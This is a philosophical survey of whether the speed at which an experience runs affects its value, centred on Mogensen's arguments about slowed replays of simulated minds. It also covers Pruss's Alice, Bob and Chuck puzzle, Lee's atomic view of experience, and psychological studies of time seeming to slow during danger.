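At normal speed, both views imply that two seconds of pain are twice as bad as one. So if we are thinking of pain at normal speed, our confidence that the longer pain is worse is no evidence against the subjective-time view. The views disagree only about the half-speed pain, which corresponds to a replay. The counterexample shows that being indistinguishable in this sense can't be what makes a replay equally bad, but it doesn't show that the replay is worse.

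The defender could also try to repair the test by allowing only pairings that match one processing step with another. Since 1,000 steps can't be paired one-to-one with 2,000, the two pains at normal speed would no longer count as indistinguishable, while Simone's copies still would. However, pairing moments by their processing steps amounts to pairing them by subjective time, so the defender would need some independent reason to think that the steps are what matters. The argument from computation is the obvious source for one. If the defender relies on it, the argument from indistinguishability may not be a separate reason to believe the equal-value claim.

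Another possible repair is to restrict the principle to experiences that line up in only one way. This would include Simone's varied life, since her first day at school matches only her copy's first day at school, but exclude the constant pains, since any moment of a uniform pain matches any other. The restriction looks designed to avoid the counterexample, though, and its proponents should explain why variety in an experience would make its clock duration irrelevant.

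Any argument that starts from what a subject can tell faces a more general worry. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that almost any condition, even pain, can be present without our being in a position to detect it. If he is right, two experiences might feel different even though their subjects could never know it, so they might also differ in value. Mogensen is inclined to think Williamson's argument fails and does not rely on it.

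### Running the same computation

The other main reason to believe the equal-value claim is that the same computation occurs on every run. Pablo Stafforini gave an early version of this argument in 2012, in the forum discussion that Tomasik had started. Stafforini suggested that hedonistic utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, should care only about which computation a machine carries out. Running it faster would not change the computation, so the quantity of pain would stay the same and only its density would differ. Tomasik agreed, and had said something similar the previous year. He thought time is relevant only because it describes how much a brain can do, and a slower brain can do less in the same time.

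Suppose a computer needs 6,000 steps to simulate a certain headache. At 100 steps per second, the headache takes a minute, and at 10 steps per second it takes ten minutes. The faster run fits ten times as much of the headache into each second, but both runs carry out the same 6,000 steps. If the steps produce the pain, both runs plausibly contain the same amount of it.

Mogensen considers a more formal version of the argument, based on Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and a computation is the sequence of configurations it goes through. The model doesn't represent how long the machine spends in each configuration or takes to reach the next. According to the argument, if the mind is essentially this sort of computation, the time it takes can't affect what the mind is like, and so can't affect the phenomenal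 component of welfare.

Mogensen replies that this argument treats a gap in the model as a fact about the mind. Critics of computational theories have long complained that these models leave out time. Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued in 1995 that cognitive processes unfold in real time, so an adequate account has to describe how they unfold as well as which ones occur. They also thought it was futile to add timing to a model that has no place for it. Defenders of computational theories disagree, and say that one can add assumptions about how long the brain needs for each operation. But both sides agree that the model is incomplete as a description of a real mind without some such addition. Since conscious experience also unfolds in time, Mogensen thinks we should presume that a timeless model of its basis is incomplete too.

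This reply seems right. A model that leaves out duration can't show that duration is irrelevant to pain, just as a musical score with no tempo marking doesn't show that tempo makes no difference to a performance. But duration isn't shown to be relevant just because a complete model would have to include it. A complete model of a brain would also have to include its temperature, and few people think a pain is worse in a warmer brain.

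Theories of computation that include timing could count a fast run and a slow run of Simone's life as different computations, but only if the timing requirements referred to a clock outside the simulation. Campero and colleagues cite O'Ritchie and Klein, who argue that in an improved version of real-time computing, getting the timing right is part of the task. For example, a car's braking system fails if it works out the correct response ten seconds late. But the system is late only in relation to the road, and in a closed simulation, a driver whose brain runs at half speed also has twice as long to brake.

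Another problem is that the amount of experience seems to depend on more than which computation occurs. Bostrom argues that when two computers run the same simulated mind in the same virtual world, there are two streams of experience, even though they are exactly alike. The alternative has the strange consequence that torturing somebody would be less bad, or not bad at all, if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere, so on this view nobody could ever add to the amount of pain.

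If Bostrom is right, two runs of a painful program contain twice as much pain as one, so Stafforini's suggestion should be amended slightly to say that each run of the same program contains the same amount of pain. This is still enough for Simone's copies, who each live through one run. But another of Bostrom's cases challenges the amended version. In it, a computer made from unreliable components goes through exactly the right sequence of states by luck. With perfectly reliable components there would be one stream of experience, and with completely random ones there would be none. A sharp cut-off between the two seems arbitrary, so Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience could vary by degrees, and that a system might even produce 0.85 of a stream, with the feel and duration of the experience unchanged. Bostrom isn't arguing that speed affects the quantity of experience. But if the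 reliability of the hardware can affect it, the fact that the sequence of steps is the same isn't enough to rule out an effect of speed.

Another of Bostrom's examples better supports the equal-value claim. Suppose an engineer replaces each basic component of the computer with two components side by side, whose outputs merge before the next step. Every operation now happens twice, but Bostrom thinks there is still only one stream of experience, because a single logic gate is far too simple to support a second one. Similarly, a computer could carry out each step twice before moving on to the next. The simulation would take twice as long, but the machine would never run the whole mind a second time. If repeating the steps side by side adds no experience, it is hard to see why repeating them one after the other would. A defender of the clock-time view can consistently answer that the slow run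 contains one longer experience rather than a second one. But this means that duplicating the steps in time adds pain while duplicating them in space doesn't, and that difference seems to need an explanation.

The argument from computation also looks stronger on some theories of consciousness than on others. An outline for Kalish's thesis, posted online as *draft amnesty week response to mogenson on subjective time*, suggests that illusionism would give the argument a firmer basis. Illusionism denies that we have the special inner experiences we seem to find when we look into our own minds. If every process in a body slowed down, the same number of neurons would fire and the glands would release the same amount of each hormone. Someone who believes in those inner experiences can say that the pain is something more than these processes and now lasts longer, but an illusionist thinks there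 is nothing more. An illusionist could still measure the firings by how long they last, but counting them would be more natural.

One can also try to make the argument without appealing to computation or assuming that a digital mind could be conscious. Suppose two identical brains go through the same physical events, but one does so at twice the speed. Its signals travel twice as fast, and the time between successive firings is half as long. It seems plausible that any good theory should give the two brains' pains the same value.

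The two brains count as going through the same events only if we leave out how long the events take. Mogensen's objection therefore seems to apply here as well, because this description, like the Turing machine, omits the very thing in dispute.

However, this description leaves out only the fact that one pain lasts twice as long as the other by the clock. Both brains have the same thoughts in the same order, and if they belong to people in closed simulations, these people will complain of the pain in the same words and remember it in the same way. A neuroscientist would want to know about the difference in duration, since it is part of how the experience occurs. Whether it affects the person's welfare is a separate question, and neither side can settle it by deciding which description of the brain is complete.

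### Slowing a mind with pauses

The equal-value claim might instead be true because a slow replay contains no more clock time of experience than a fast one. Campero and colleagues quote puzzles from Shiller about pausing a computation midway through an experience for 1,000 years. The experience might stretch across the whole pause, or the subject might feel nothing until the program resumes. If the subject feels nothing, a one-second pain is still a one-second pain with a long interruption, and the pause adds nothing whether experience is measured in clock time or subjective time.

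Now suppose the pauses are short and frequent. The operators run one step, wait as long as the step took, run the next step, and so on. This replay has a speed factor of one half and takes twice as long as the original. But if nobody feels anything during the pauses, the two runs contain the same clock time of pain, and the clock-time view also implies they are equally bad.

Lowering a processor's clock speed mostly lengthens the delay before the next step and does not slow the signals travelling through its circuits. The operators vary the speed of Simone's replays by adjusting the hardware's clock speed, so the slow runs may differ from the fast ones mainly in how much waiting they contain. Mogensen allows in a note that if experience comes in short bursts separated by unconsciousness, one might deny that her experiences take up different amounts of clock time on different runs. The second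 step of the inference would then fail, because clock time could explain the equal values.

The upload may feel something between steps, because its circuits go on holding the same state, and perhaps an experience lasts as long as the state that produces it. If so, pausing the program for 1,000 years during a stab of pain would make the pain last 1,000 years. The upload would be unable to think about the pain in that time, and would carry on afterwards as if only an instant had passed. On the clock-time view, this could be one of the worst things ever to happen to anybody. That is very hard to believe, so defenders of the view have good reason to hold that nothing is experienced during a pause.

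People who hold the clock-time view but don't count pauses as time in pain face an awkward comparison. Operators could run a painful program at half speed either by inserting pauses or by making every signal travel half as fast. The steps are the same and take just as long overall, and the simulated person could never discover which method the operators had used. Yet on this view, slowing the signals makes the pain twice as bad, while inserting pauses makes no difference. This isn't a contradiction, but it makes the view less simple than the idea that more time in pain is more pain, because one would need to know exactly when during each step the pain occurs.

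### How much support the claim still has

Mogensen concludes that we shouldn't believe the equal-value claim, but the replies to the two arguments support only the weaker conclusion that we shouldn't believe it for those two reasons. Refuting the claim would require showing that a slow replay of a pain is worse than a fast one. Only the pair of uniform pains seems to show this, and the subjective-time view can agree that the longer one is worse if the mind is running at normal speed. A refutation would also need the premise that a half-speed pain is like a normal-speed pain of the same clock duration in every way that matters to welfare. That premise may be true, and puzzles about constant experience from Lee and the philosopher Alexander Pruss give some reason to take it seriously, but the replies don't establish it.

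Mogensen's paper came out in the philosophy journal *Noûs* in November 2025, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet. In an outline responding to an earlier preprint, Kalish suggests one way a defender of subjective time could answer. Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. On this method, a principle gains credibility when its implications match our judgments about cases. The equal-value claim is a judgment about a case, and many people accept it before hearing any argument about Turing machines. A principle that explained the claim would therefore gain some support, even if nobody could prove the claim independently.

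How much people's judgment that a life replayed at another speed is equally good supports that claim depends on why they accept it. They often say first that the people in the simulation can't tell the difference, or that the program is the same. Mogensen criticises both reasons. If the judgment rests on them, it should weaken once we see that they fail, so it shouldn't be counted at full strength. If people still find the claim obvious after accepting Mogensen's criticisms, their judgment is better evidence.

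A less extreme case is a copy of Simone who runs at twice normal speed and lives for forty years by an outside clock. She falls in love, raises children and grows old, and she enjoys every summer as much as Simone did. It is hard to believe that her life contains only half as much happiness as Simone's. This reaction seems fairly robust, though it may come partly from the number of good things that happen to her, which is the same at any speed. A steady ache has no such events to count, and it is much less obvious that a half-speed replay lasting two hours is no worse than the original hour.

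## Constant pleasure and the problem of continuous experience

A steady pleasure or pain is a good test of how to measure experiences because it doesn't change while it lasts. The philosopher Alexander Pruss uses one to construct a puzzle about speed. In *Pleasure and pain are discrete* (2016), he argues that if pleasure can be continuous, four plausible assumptions about its value contradict each other.

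### Alice, Bob and Chuck

Three people come into existence at 1 o'clock. Alice lives for one hour and feels the same innocent pleasure throughout, with no pain. Bob lives for two hours. His first hour is exactly like Alice's, and his second repeats it. Chuck has the same stream of experience as Bob but goes through it twice as fast, so he lives for one hour by the clock. Chuck is a replay of Bob with a *k* of 2, while Chuck and Alice make a fixed-interval comparison.

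Pruss makes four assumptions about how good such lives are, as far as pleasure and pain go:

1. Equal replays: people with the same internal stream of experience have equally good lives, even if their streams run at different rates.
2. Equal moments: people who live through the same period of clock time, and feel the same pleasure or pain as each other at every moment of it, have equally good lives.
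3. Transitivity: if one life is exactly as good as another, and that life is exactly as good as a third, then all three are equally good.
4. Repetition: it is better to have the same pleasant experience twice than to have it once.

If Bob were bored in the second hour, it would not be the same experience as the first. So the fact that pleasures get boring does not refute Repetition, though it can make it sound false.

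The contradiction follows in a few lines:

1. Pick any time *t* between 1 and 2 o'clock. Alice's pleasure never changes, so it is the same at *t* as at 1:30.
2. Bob's first hour is just like Alice's, so at 1:30 Bob feels what Alice feels.
3. Chuck goes through Bob's stream at double speed, so at 1:15 Chuck feels what Bob feels at 1:30.
4. Chuck's pleasure never changes either, so it is the same at *t* as at 1:15.
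5. Alice and Chuck therefore feel the same pleasure at *t*. Since *t* could be any time in the hour, Equal moments implies that their lives are equally good.
6. Equal replays implies that Chuck's life and Bob's are equally good.
7. By Transitivity, Alice's life is as good as Bob's.
8. But Bob has Alice's pleasant hour twice, so by Repetition Bob's life is better.

If the pleasure has an intensity of 1 per minute, the clock-time and subjective-time totals are as follows.

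| Person | Clock-time total | Subjective-time total |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 60 | 60 |
| Bob | 120 | 120 |
| Chuck | 60 | 120 |

Neither column contains a contradiction, but each view conflicts with an assumption that looks obvious. The clock-time view gives Chuck the same total as Alice, so it is incompatible with Equal replays. The subjective-time view gives Chuck the same total as Bob, so it is incompatible with Equal moments.

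### What each answer costs

Someone who rejects Equal replays has to say that Chuck's life is half as good as Bob's, although Chuck goes through everything that Bob does. This seems easier to accept than the same claim about Simone's copies, because so little happens to Bob. It is also somewhat unclear why Chuck's stream counts as the same as Bob's but Alice's does not, since every moment of all three streams feels alike. If two streams are the same whenever their moments match up in order, Alice's stream is also the same as Bob's, under the pairing used earlier to match a one-second pain with a two-second one. Equal replays would then contradict Repetition even without Chuck's case.

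To avoid this, a defender of Equal replays must hold that a stream has a length in addition to how each of its moments feels. The number of processing steps could determine that length. But Chuck's stream would then be longer than Alice's, and it would no longer be obvious that matching moments make their lives equally good. So anyone who holds a version of Equal replays that is consistent with Repetition already has some reason to doubt Equal moments.

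Rejecting Equal moments also has a drawback, because the value of Chuck's hour then depends on something Chuck doesn't feel at any point during it. In the subjective-time formula this is the factor T′(t), which doubles the weight of each of Chuck's minutes without making any of them more pleasant. A commenter on Pruss's post suggested a different reason to reject the assumption, namely that lifetime happiness can only be a judgement someone makes looking back. On this view, Chuck would judge by an internal clock and agree with Bob, while observers who couldn't see that clock would treat Chuck like Alice. However, Chuck stops existing at 2 o'clock and may never look back on anything, and it would be strange if there were then no answer to how much pleasure Chuck had.

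Pruss keeps all four assumptions and concludes that pleasure can't be continuous. A pleasure that lasts must consist of a finite number of pieces, each of which is either instantaneous or takes some time but has no shorter pleasures as parts. Suppose Alice has one flash of pleasure per second, 3,600 in total. Bob has 7,200, and Chuck has 7,200 in a single hour. Chuck's life is then as good as Bob's and better than Alice's. Equal moments doesn't apply to Alice and Chuck, because at some moments Chuck has a flash and Alice doesn't.

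This solution works less well if the pieces take up time. If each of Alice's pieces fills a whole second and each of Chuck's fills half a second, both are partway through an equally pleasant piece at almost every moment of the hour. Equal moments then seems to apply again, and the contradiction comes back.

Measuring experiences by counting pieces also faces a more general objection. Mogensen argues that even if human experience comes in pieces, nothing about consciousness seems to require this, so continuous minds should be possible. One would then have to say that an hour of pain in such a mind contains exactly one experience, uncountably many, or no number at all. If the answer is one, eight hours of pain are no worse for that mind than one second, provided that it is unconscious before and after. Pruss could answer that the puzzle shows continuous minds to be impossible, but that is a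 strong conclusion about the nature of minds to draw from four assumptions about value. It seems more natural to suspect one of the assumptions.

### Ticks and transitions

In *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again* (2020), Pruss reconsidered the problem using the example of someone enjoying the video game Asteroids. If the game and the player's brain slowed down together, the player wouldn't notice, and the pleasure would have the same value but take longer to arrive. Yet a person who enjoys a constant pleasure for ten minutes gets about twice as much as one who enjoys it for five, and slowing a player to half speed can turn five minutes of pleasure into ten.

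In 2020 Pruss argued that the problem would be worse if time were discrete, with a shortest possible unit, having previously thought that discrete time might remove it. Any such unit would be around the Planck time, roughly 5 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds, and slowing a player down doesn't lengthen it. If the software runs at half speed and drugs slow the player's brain, the game takes up twice as many units of time. If each unit is pleasant, the player gets twice the pleasure. Mogensen made the related point in a forum exchange that the smallest units of time need not line up with the steps of a computation, so a change of clock speed could spread the same computation over more or fewer units.

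Pruss next considers a clock in the brain, with pleasure occurring only when the clock ticks. A slowed player has as many ticks as before, which seems to be the right result. But biological clocks are not perfectly abrupt, so each tick lasts for some time. Suppose a game contains 600 ticks of a tenth of a second each, which gives 60 seconds of pleasure. At half speed, each tick lasts a fifth of a second, so slowing the player still doubles the duration of pleasure, to 120 seconds.

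The only solution Pruss could see was to deny that anyone feels pleasure or pain at an instant. Some computer processors keep time with a voltage that switches between high and low, and each drop from high to low takes a little time. In Pruss's toy model, a pleasure occurs over an interval if the interval contains a transition like this in the brain's clock, together with some further state that is not pleasant on its own. The number of pleasures is the number of these transitions. Slowing the brain makes each transition longer but doesn't add any, so the total stays the same.

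On this model, Equal moments can't be right as stated. If nobody feels anything at an instant, then any two people who live through the same hour match at every instant, even if one is in bliss and the other in agony. Pruss could restate the assumption in terms of intervals, but then Alice and Chuck would not match, because most intervals contain more of Chuck's transitions than of Alice's. The model therefore leads to the same conclusions as the subjective-time view, and one can read it as a proposal about what subjective duration is.

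Pruss notes that the model will bother presentists, who think that only the present exists, since no pleasure would ever exist in a present instant. An argument in a later paper, *Consciousness and the open future* (Pruss 2025), raises another difficulty. The paper supposes that there is a shortest time for which a human being can be in pain. Halfway through a pain of that length, whether you are in pain depends on what happens next. If a laser destroys your head before the time is up, you were never in pain. If the future is open, so that there are no facts yet about chancy events, then at the halfway point there is no fact about whether you are in pain, which Pruss considers absurd. One could avoid this result by denying that the future is open, but whether you are in pain would still depend on the future. The transition model has the same dependence, because half a transition is not yet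 a pleasure.

In *Experience and Time*, Builes and Impagnatiello argue that this dependence is unacceptable whatever the future is like. They imagine you and a perfect duplicate in identical rooms, each staring at a red wall. Immediately after noon, a bomb destroys your duplicate. Surely your duplicate was conscious at noon, as you were, since nothing unusual had happened in either room by then. So if you are conscious at a given time, you must be having some experience that doesn't extend beyond that time.

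Suppose also that the most basic experiences all last at least some minimum length, *L*. If you are conscious at noon, you must be having an experience that is complete by noon and began at least *L* earlier, so you were already conscious at noon minus *L*. The same reasoning applies at noon minus *L*, then at noon minus 2*L*, and so on without end, so you would always have to have been conscious. Builes and Impagnatiello conclude that basic experiences have no minimum length and occur at instants. They add that the argument works equally well if time is discrete, with units of time in place of instants.

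There are reasons to resist this conclusion. Builes and Impagnatiello acknowledge that many philosophers find it hard to conceive of a pain that lasts no time at all, and that the brain processes behind experiences take time. In an ordinary brain, the dependence on the future might also cover only a few milliseconds, which is perhaps acceptable. It is harder to accept in a slow simulation. A transition that takes a millisecond at normal speed takes a year in a mind running about 30 billion times slower. Whether that mind is feeling pleasure today could then depend on whether the simulation is still running months later.

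A reader commenting on Pruss's 2025 post suggests a way to avoid this. A pain signal might build up unconsciously and produce a conscious state only at the end, in which the pain seems to have lasted a while. Nobody's consciousness would then depend on the future. But that conscious state would presumably have some duration too, which a slower brain would stretch, so one could ask again whether stretching it adds pain.

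### Quickly and Slowly

Lee uses a similar case to reach a more radical conclusion. Two people, Quickly and Slowly, are named for how fast the world seems to them to change. Slowly has the faster mind, so a one-second event seems as long to Slowly as a two-second event does to Quickly. Each has five minutes of equally intense pain, measured by the same clock. Intuitively, Slowly has the worse time, because the pain lasts longer from Slowly's point of view.

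Lee thinks there may be no relevant difference between the two pains, because of what Lee calls the atomic view of experience. On this view, when you hear one note followed by another, you have a single experience that presents both notes in order and has no shorter experiences as parts. The stream of consciousness is a series of these atoms. On the extensional view, by contrast, your experience has an earlier part, in which you hear the first note, and a later part, in which you hear the second. Lee defends the atomic view in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* by appealing to how the brain represents time. Roughly, the brain has to collect signals that arrive at different moments and combine them into one representation of what happened, and Lee identifies the experience with the completed representation.

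If the atomic view is right, what five minutes of pain is like depends only on what its atoms are like. Quickly and Slowly are in equal pain at every moment, and their pains last equally long by the clock, so each moment of one matches a moment of the other. Slowly may have more thoughts during the five minutes and may afterwards have a stronger sense of how long they took, but Lee regards these as facts about Slowly's other mental states, not about the pain.

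This seems to support Equal moments and the clock-time view, but Lee also denies that clock duration is part of what an experience is like. Each moment of a steady five-minute pain matches a moment three times as far into a steady fifteen-minute pain, so by the same reasoning the two pains don't differ intrinsically as experiences, even when one ordinary person has both.

Lee considers some ways of avoiding this result. The atoms might take up time, but if each lasted a millisecond and overlapped with its neighbours, one could still match them up in the same way. Each moment might also include a sense of how fast time is passing. To show that this would not help, Lee imagines Quickly and Slowly watching the same film at different speeds, chosen so that their experiences match at every stage. Their experiences run at different rates, but neither feels anything at any stage that would reveal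 the difference.

Lee accepts the paradoxical conclusion. The closest thing an extended pain has to a felt length is how long it seems, in retrospect, to have lasted. This is a poor measure of how bad the pain was, because it can change in the moments after the pain ends, and someone badly disoriented by the pain may have no impression of its length at all. Lee infers that our preferences for smaller quantities of pain may lack the basis we thought they had, and that we should arguably revise them.

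It is very hard to believe that an hour of pain is no worse than five minutes of it, so this conclusion seems to count against one of Lee's premises. The weakest is probably the assumption that one pain can be worse than another only if they feel different. It is worse for two people to have headaches than for one to, although neither feels the other's headache. Pain could add up over time in the same way. Someone could accept the atomic view and still hold that a pain is worse if it lasts longer by the clock, or if it contains more atoms. Counting atoms may not always be possible, because Lee allows them to overlap in a messy continuum, but a digital simulation at least has a definite number of steps.

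The atomic view is also controversial. Viera (2019) argues in *The fragmentary model of temporal experience and the mirroring constraint* that the atomic and extensional views are both false as general theories, because temporal experience is not a single thing. If so, the paradox would depend on how pain in particular is organised, and evidence about hearing melodies or seeing movement might not settle that.

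Lee's later chapter *Making sense of subjective time* also discusses minds like Slowly's. According to Phillips, in *The significance of temporal experience*, Lee asks there how time could flow at different rates for two people when neither is under an illusion. One natural idea is that we experience durations relative to the pace of some internal process. Lee finds serious difficulties with such proposals, so it remains puzzling what the difference between Quickly and Slowly would consist in.

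### Idle gaps, stretched steps and pauses

These puzzles matter in practice for simulated minds because, as with Simone's replays, operators can slow a program either by lengthening the idle gaps between steps or by making each step take longer.

Suppose a steady pleasure takes 1,000 steps. At normal speed, the circuits spend one millisecond of each step switching and one millisecond waiting, so the pleasure lasts two seconds. The operators could halve the speed by lengthening each wait to three milliseconds, or by making the switching and the waiting take two milliseconds each. They could also leave the speed alone and pause the program for an hour between two steps. The table assumes that, in Pruss's model, each step contains one transition.

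| What measures the pleasure | Normal speed | Longer gaps | Stretched steps | One-hour pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time, including gaps | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 3,602 seconds |
| Clock time spent switching | 1 second | 1 second | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Subjective time | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Number of transitions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

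On Lee's view, none of these rows gives the true amount of pleasure, because there is no such amount.

If the gaps between steps counted, a long pause at a pleasant moment would be enormously valuable. A defender of the clock-time view will therefore probably count only the time spent switching, even though this means that stretching the steps adds pleasure while lengthening the gaps doesn't.

Leaving out the gaps also limits how much a speedup can add. Mogensen works this out for a brain in which each burst of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and is followed by a gap of *y* milliseconds. Pain then fills a fraction *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. Packing the bursts more tightly can at most fill all of it, which multiplies the pain by

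(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

In the example above, *x* and *y* are both 1, so removing every gap would double the pleasure in a clock hour. Faster switching would add nothing after that, because pleasure would already fill the whole hour. A millionfold speedup could produce a million times as much pain per clock hour only if pain filled no more than a millionth of the time at normal speed. Mogensen also sees no reason to assume that bursts stay the same length when they become more frequent. If they shrink in proportion, the pleasure in a clock hour does not increase at all.

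The last two rows of the table avoid these results, but it isn't obvious which steps or transitions to count. If an engineer moves an upload to a less efficient chip that needs ten times as many cycles for each event in the simulated brain, the chip goes through ten times as many voltage transitions. It would be strange if this made the upload ten times happier. Pruss's model therefore seems to require counting transitions in the simulated brain's own clock rather than in the chip.

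A perfectly constant pleasure raises a further problem. If nothing about the upload changed from one step to the next, each step would return the same state it was given. A programmer could then skip 999 of the 1,000 steps and get the same result. On the subjective-time view, skipping them would apparently remove nearly all of the pleasure, even though they would only have reproduced the existing state. Real minds are probably never like this, because their memories and internal clocks keep changing. But the example suggests that our intuitions about replays may depend on the variety of ordinary experience, and that they are a less reliable guide to the cases of Alice, Bob and Chuck.

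Finally, the operators might pause the program in the middle of one of Pruss's transitions. If they restart it an hour later, the transition finishes and counts as one pleasure, just as it would have without the pause. If they delete the upload instead, the transition never finishes and there was no such pleasure. So whether the upload is in the middle of a pleasure during that hour depends on what the operators later decide. Builes and Impagnatiello would reject this, because they hold that what someone feels at an instant depends only on their physical state at that instant and any laws that connect physical states to experiences. On their view, the paused upload feels pleasure if a circuit that is only holding its state is in the right physical condition for it, and otherwise feels nothing, whether or not anybody restarts the program.

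## What subjective duration is and whether it matters

Many people favour subjective time because they think a pain is worse the longer it feels. But we have only a hazy grasp of felt duration, so our sense that it matters may be unreliable. Mogensen tests the idea by looking for good theories of what felt duration consists in, then asking whether that thing, described plainly, would still seem to make a pain worse. If it wouldn't, felt duration probably seemed important only because we didn't know what it was.

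Mogensen finds two theories of felt duration plausible. On one, it depends on how fast we think compared with the events we perceive. On the other, it depends on how many separate frames make up our experience. Mogensen argues that felt duration doesn't matter in itself on either theory. The argument doesn't rule out a better theory, and Mogensen presents it as a challenge to anyone who thinks there is one.

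### Separating felt duration from judged duration

A mistaken belief about how long a pain lasted doesn't make the pain any better or worse, so the theories have to explain something other than judged duration. Psychologists have some evidence that felt duration is separate from judged duration. In experiments that Mogensen cites, people's reports of how quickly time was passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone lasted, for tones of up to half a minute, though the two were related at longer durations.

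Reports of felt duration are hard to interpret. Wearden and colleagues suggested in 2014 that people who say time flew often mean only that they looked at a clock and found it was later than they thought. That is an inference, and it needn't involve any feeling that time was passing quickly.

Comparing felt duration between different kinds of minds is even harder, because time presumably seems to pass at a normal rate to each of them. Mogensen suggests finding out what changes in a person when time seems unusually slow, then asking whether its normal level differs between minds. For example, if time seems slow to us when our thoughts speed up, a creature whose thoughts are always that fast would live through more felt time than we do, even though time never seems slow to it.

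The answer could also affect how we compare ordinary pleasures and pains. Time tends to drag when we are in pain and pass quickly when we are enjoying ourselves. If felt duration is the right measure, an hour of pain usually counts for more than an hour of equally intense pleasure. Mogensen points out that this would help explain the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld's claim that a period of very intense happiness would not make up for an equally long period of equally intense suffering.

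### The speed of thought

Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, and Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, both use the speed of thought to explain why time seems to slow down in emergencies. Phillips argues that we are aware of how long events last relative to the thinking, imagining and remembering we do while perceiving them. If a climber falls for one second and has as many thoughts as usually fill ten, the fall will seem to last much longer than a second. The climber's experience itself need not last longer than the fall.

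Much of the evidence comes from people who survived accidents. In 1892 the geologist Albert Heim reported that nearly 95% of the climbers who had told him about their falls described great mental quickness and an expansion of time. In the 1970s Noyes and Kletti ran two surveys that were more systematic. In the first, 75% of 85 participants said that time outside them seemed to slow down, and 68% said their thoughts sped up. The figures in the second, with 101 participants, were 72% and 61%. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour, felt as if the car took five minutes to stop, when it really took a few seconds.

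Phillips finds it significant that survivors often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. If they simply perceived the world as running slowly, it would be unclear why they also say their thoughts were fast. But if they perceive only how fast their thoughts run relative to the world, both descriptions are natural. They will say that the world was slow if they treat the speed of their thoughts as normal, and that their thoughts were fast if they treat the speed of the world as normal.

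Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested whether frightened people see the world in something like slow motion. Volunteers wore a small display that flickered between a number and its negative image. People can read the number when the flicker is slow, but at high speeds the two images merge and the display looks blank. The researchers found the speed at which each volunteer could no longer read the numbers, then shortened the flicker's period by another 6 milliseconds. The volunteers tried to read the display as they fell backwards 31 metres from a tower into a net. The fall took about 2.5 seconds. If fear had sped up their vision enough, they should have been able to read the numbers.

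Seven of the volunteers also used a stopwatch to show how long the fall seemed to take. Before their own turn, they watched somebody else fall, pictured the drop and gave an average of 2.17 seconds. After their own fall they gave 2.96 seconds, 36% longer. Stetson and colleagues calculated that if vision had also speeded up by 36%, the volunteers would have scored about 79% on the numbers. They scored much lower, and no better than people who did the test on the ground. The researchers suggest that fear leads the brain to store richer memories, which people later mistake for memories of a longer event. If so, the slowing is in judged duration, and it wouldn't make a painful accident any worse.

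Arstila doubts that the experiment shows this. Its published report doesn't mention anyone asking the volunteers whether time slowed down for them. They also knew what was coming, while survivors mostly describe slowed time in sudden danger. And before doing a task, people tend to underestimate how long it will take, which might explain the difference in stopwatch times without any effect of fear. More fundamentally, the flicker test measures an early stage of vision, and thought could speed up while that stage stayed the same.

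The memory explanation also doesn't easily account for what people managed to do during their accidents. A pilot whose nose wheel collapsed during a launch recalled more than a dozen necessary actions in about three seconds. Arstila argues that people in such situations often could not have saved themselves without thinking unusually fast.

Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four possible explanations of slowed time: the senses record more data, the brain samples more of that data, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores it more densely. Arstila and Phillips favour faster processing, perhaps with more sampling. This seems the best explanation of the accident reports, but the evidence is far from conclusive. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* reports a poll on 280 experiences of slowed time in which 87% thought the slowing was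 real and happened at the time, but they too were relying on memory. Laboratory results are mixed. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports an experiment with the result stated in its title.

### Whether racing thoughts make a pain worse

Suppose the speed-of-thought theory is right, and you have a toothache for a minute while your thoughts race through ten minutes' worth of thinking. Mogensen thinks the toothache is no worse merely because your thoughts moved faster relative to the events around you. Racing thoughts might make it worse indirectly, for instance by making you pay more attention to the pain or imagine terrible outcomes. But they would probably do this by making the pain more intense, and the question is how much each moment counts when the intensity stays the same.

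One could object that plain descriptions always make things sound unimportant. If pain turned out to be the firing of certain nerve fibres, we would still care about pain, even though we don't care about nerve fibres. Mogensen replies that it is controversial whether pain is nothing more than events in the nervous system. The speed-of-thought theory also differs from this account of pain because it describes felt duration in terms we already understand from experience, such as thinking and perceiving. If felt duration still seems unimportant in those terms, we can't blame the unfamiliar vocabulary of neuroscience. Kalish accepts this reply in *The Subject in Subjective Time* because we know directly what is bad about pain but not what is bad about felt duration.

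But Kalish thinks Mogensen is considering the wrong thoughts. If you sped up your mental processes one at a time, at first you would just have the familiar experience of a racing mind. Once you reached the processes responsible for perception, the world around you would start to look as if it were moving in slow motion. Kalish suspects that when people hear "thinking faster", they picture only the racing mind. Somewhat similarly, people sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than a general claim that includes it, because the general claim doesn't bring the right example to mind.

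This criticism is fair, since Mogensen's claim is explicitly about non-perceptual thought. However, it makes the theory quite different from the one Phillips defends, in which non-perceptual thought gives us our sense of duration. It also doesn't explain why a pain should be worse when the perceiving processes run faster. Kalish's explanation depends on treating those processes as the subject who feels the pain, which is a further and more controversial step.

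The free-fall experiment might also be a problem for Kalish. We don't know whether the volunteers experienced slow motion. If they did, their vision didn't measurably improve, which would suggest that the world can look slow without the perceiving processes speeding up.

Lee makes a different objection to Phillips, that mental activity alone doesn't produce a sense of duration, however much of it there is. The mind also needs a mechanism that uses this activity to keep time. A creature without one could have many thoughts in a minute and no sense of how long the minute was. This seems right, and it makes felt duration look even less important to wellbeing, since it would be strange for a pain to become worse because the mechanism timed it differently.

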